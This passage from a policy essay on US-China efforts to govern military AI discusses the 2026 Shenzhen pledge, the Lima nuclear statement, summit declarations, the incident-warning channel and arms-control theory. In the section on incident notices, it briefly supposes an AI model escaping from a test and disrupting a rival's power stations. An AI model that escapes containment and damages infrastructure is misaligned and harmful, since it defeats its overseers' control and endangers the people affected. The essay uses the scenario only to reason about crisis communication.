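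Bessent also described the promise in two ways, first as human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as barring AI from acting alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target after jamming had cut its radio link would break the first version of the promise but probably not the second. "Involved" is just as vague, because it could describe an officer who weighs the evidence for an hour or one who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

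The understanding resembles one that Xi reached with Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024, when both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the new dialogue, Asia Society called the Lima understanding the only concrete one on AI between the two countries. Neither leader gave up much, since a government has little reason to let software start a nuclear war. Each country also has almost no way to check the other's promise, because the evidence is inside its rival's most secret command systems.

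The Lima statement may still be useful because it gives officials in both countries an argument against anyone who later proposes automating a launch to save time, and gives each government a little less reason to fear that the other is automating its launches. But a government that came to believe automation would protect its missiles could break the promise without its rival noticing.

### Declarations and the states that declined them

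The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but split over statements at the next two summits. China did not join the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined to. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026, along with more than 80 other countries. Its commitments are voluntary, and critics thought they were too general to protect anyone.

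Military AI has its own series of meetings, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the more detailed document agreed in Seoul the following year. At the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

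The declaration in A Coruña was not legally binding, and a government that expected to ignore it could have signed for the good publicity, so the refusals are informative. The two leading powers may have thought that even a voluntary principle would give allies or critics at home grounds to criticize them. They may also have disliked the forum more than the content, which would make their refusals weaker evidence of how willing they are to accept limits from each other.

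A UN expert group on autonomous weapons has met since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. It works by consensus, so any military power can block a result. In late 2025 more than 150 states supported a General Assembly resolution urging progress, but the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. The group's task was to draft elements of a possible instrument, and it was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Governments would still have to negotiate, sign and ratify any instrument.

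None of these commitments carries a penalty beyond embarrassment. They differ more in depth and in how easily a rival could check them.

| Commitment | Depth | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI summit declarations | Very shallow | Attendance, published reports and new institutions |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Very shallow while neither side wants to automate a launch | Almost nothing |
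| A Coruña principles on military AI | Shallow, and the two leading powers declined them | Published policies, but not conduct in battle |
| US-China incident channel | Shallow | Whether a warning arrives, but not whether the sender is withholding one |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Depends on what counts as "major" | Almost nothing |
| Possible UN rules on autonomous weapons | Could be deep | Little, since new software can make a weapon autonomous |

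### Why incident notices come first

The incident channel was an easy place to start because each government has its own reason to use it. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* warns that a rival could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Suppose an American model escapes from a test and disrupts Chinese power stations, with a 20 percent chance that China will read this as an attack and each side will lose 50 units as a result. If a prompt warning lowers that chance to 5 percent, it reduces each side's expected loss by 7.5. If embarrassment counts as a loss of 1 for the American government, it still gains 6.5 by sending the warning, whether or not China would do the same.

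This calculation holds without punishment and with little trust. Concern about relative gains makes the warning less attractive but need not prevent it. China gains 1 more than the United States. A government that subtracted 80 percent of its rival's gain from its own would value sending the warning at only 0.5, but it would still be better off sending it. A short notice also gives away much less than an inspection, since the sender can describe what went wrong without revealing how it trains its models.

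But the warning is useful only if the other side believes it, and a state that had launched a real attack would also want to call it an accident. To tell the two apart, the victim would want technical evidence, such as records of what the model did, but these could expose the sender's methods or the weakness that the model exploited. The channel will therefore work best for accidents that the victim can partly confirm on its own.

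A communication channel also helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US Secretary of Defense. The Chinese government has often withheld communication when angry, which is when American officials tend to want it most. An AI channel run by technical staff might avoid this problem, but the September texts do not provide for one.

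### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that "arms control" should cover any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. By that definition, an incident channel counts as arms control even if it leads to no further agreement.

Many supporters hope that modest agreements will lead to stronger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, agreed to ban most nuclear tests that summer and limited their missiles in 1972. The sequence suggests that one agreement can lead to another, but the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments in 1962, and that fear may explain both the hotline and the test ban.

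Chinese advocates make a similar case. The Tsinghua scholar in *China US launch AI dialogue* considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers cooperation in narrow areas where the risks are clearly shared, such as evaluation methods, joint exercises and agreed terminology. Xiao argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Such work could supply what a deeper treaty would need, including a common definition of an incident and officials who know whom to call.

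A rival's incident notices would be weak evidence of its good intentions. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival would honour a serious limit on AI. A trustworthy rival would send incident notices 95 percent of the time, and an untrustworthy one 90 percent, since both benefit from them. After receiving a notice, the government should raise its confidence only from 50 to 51 percent. That is still below the 53 percent a state needs before it holds back in the RAND example with a shared danger of 3.

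Suppose the rival verifiably shuts down a tenth of its training chips for a year, and that a trustworthy state would do this 80 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one 20 percent. Confidence that the rival is trustworthy then rises from 50 to 80 percent. A step builds trust to the extent that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to take it, and such a state would readily accept everything the two governments have agreed so far.

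Colin Gray, a sceptic of arms control, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that it fails when it matters most, because the hostility that makes states want limits also prevents them from agreeing on any. States friendly enough to agree easily have little need for limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which shows that a treaty without inspections can give honest members false confidence. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

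Gray's paradox is too strong as a general rule. The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals when they signed the 1987 missile treaty and let in each other's inspectors. But the paradox describes the AI record so far quite well, since the two leading powers have agreed where their interests hardly conflict and have not agreed to limit the pace of development.

A milder scepticism is common in Washington. Before the September summit, Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, advised judging it by whether the two sides carried out their commitments, not by how many new ones they announced (Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*). He also wanted Trump to keep his leverage over technology. By Harding's standard, the incident channel remains unproven until someone uses it.

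Small steps can also take the place of restraint. A leader under pressure to act on AI can point to a dialogue, and the pressure may ease. This danger is hard to measure because nobody knows what the governments would have done without the dialogue. In this case, the dialogue probably displaced little restraint, because Trump had ruled out guardrails before the talks began.

### Volatile politics and reluctant governments

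Jane Vaynman, whose work with Coe and Volpe explains why inspection is so difficult, argues in a 2026 book that domestic political volatility can make agreements between adversaries possible. A government that is certain its rival will cheat has no use for a treaty with inspections. If the rival's leadership or governing coalition changes, the government becomes less certain and can use an agreement to find out what the new leaders want. The 1987 missile treaty, signed two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, fits this pattern.

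Volatility can also end the cooperation it makes possible, as it did with the Geneva channel. A formal American treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. The September agreement needed no vote, so it was quick to reach and will be easy to abandon. China has to discount any American promise by the chance that the next president will not keep it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists shifting politics in Washington among the threats to the two countries' improved relations, alongside an unfinished tariff deal and new American restrictions on AI chips.

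On 16 November, the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Bessent saw no contradiction between these restrictions and the pledge on military AI. He called American technological leadership the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and said that the pledge had "nothing to do with competition", as AsiaOne reports. His description is fair because the agreement is shallow, which also helps explain why the two leaders could reach it.

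The American government has openly refused to slow AI development. The day after Xi left Washington, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This could be a bargaining position, but Trump's chip policy is consistent with the statement, and Beijing would be rash to assume he is bluffing.

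In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the call. This suggests that leading developers see themselves in something like a stag hunt. Governments usually have to worry that their companies will resist a treaty, but here several of the most important companies were asking for coordination that their government did not want to provide.

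However, a company gives up very little by calling for a slowdown, and all four men lead businesses that kept competing. The leading companies would also benefit commercially from a pause that preserved their position, and a Chinese developer could reasonably suspect this motive. American firms that agreed among themselves to delay their products would risk violating competition law, so they would probably need the government's permission even for a pause at home.

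The companies could still make an agreement between governments easier. They know what their chips are doing, and even before a treaty required it, they could build the records and seals that inspectors would need. They could also report accidents to their own government quickly enough for it to warn Beijing. But they cannot supply evidence that Chinese developers would slow down too, and without it, a White House determined to stay ahead is unlikely to act on the companies' advice.
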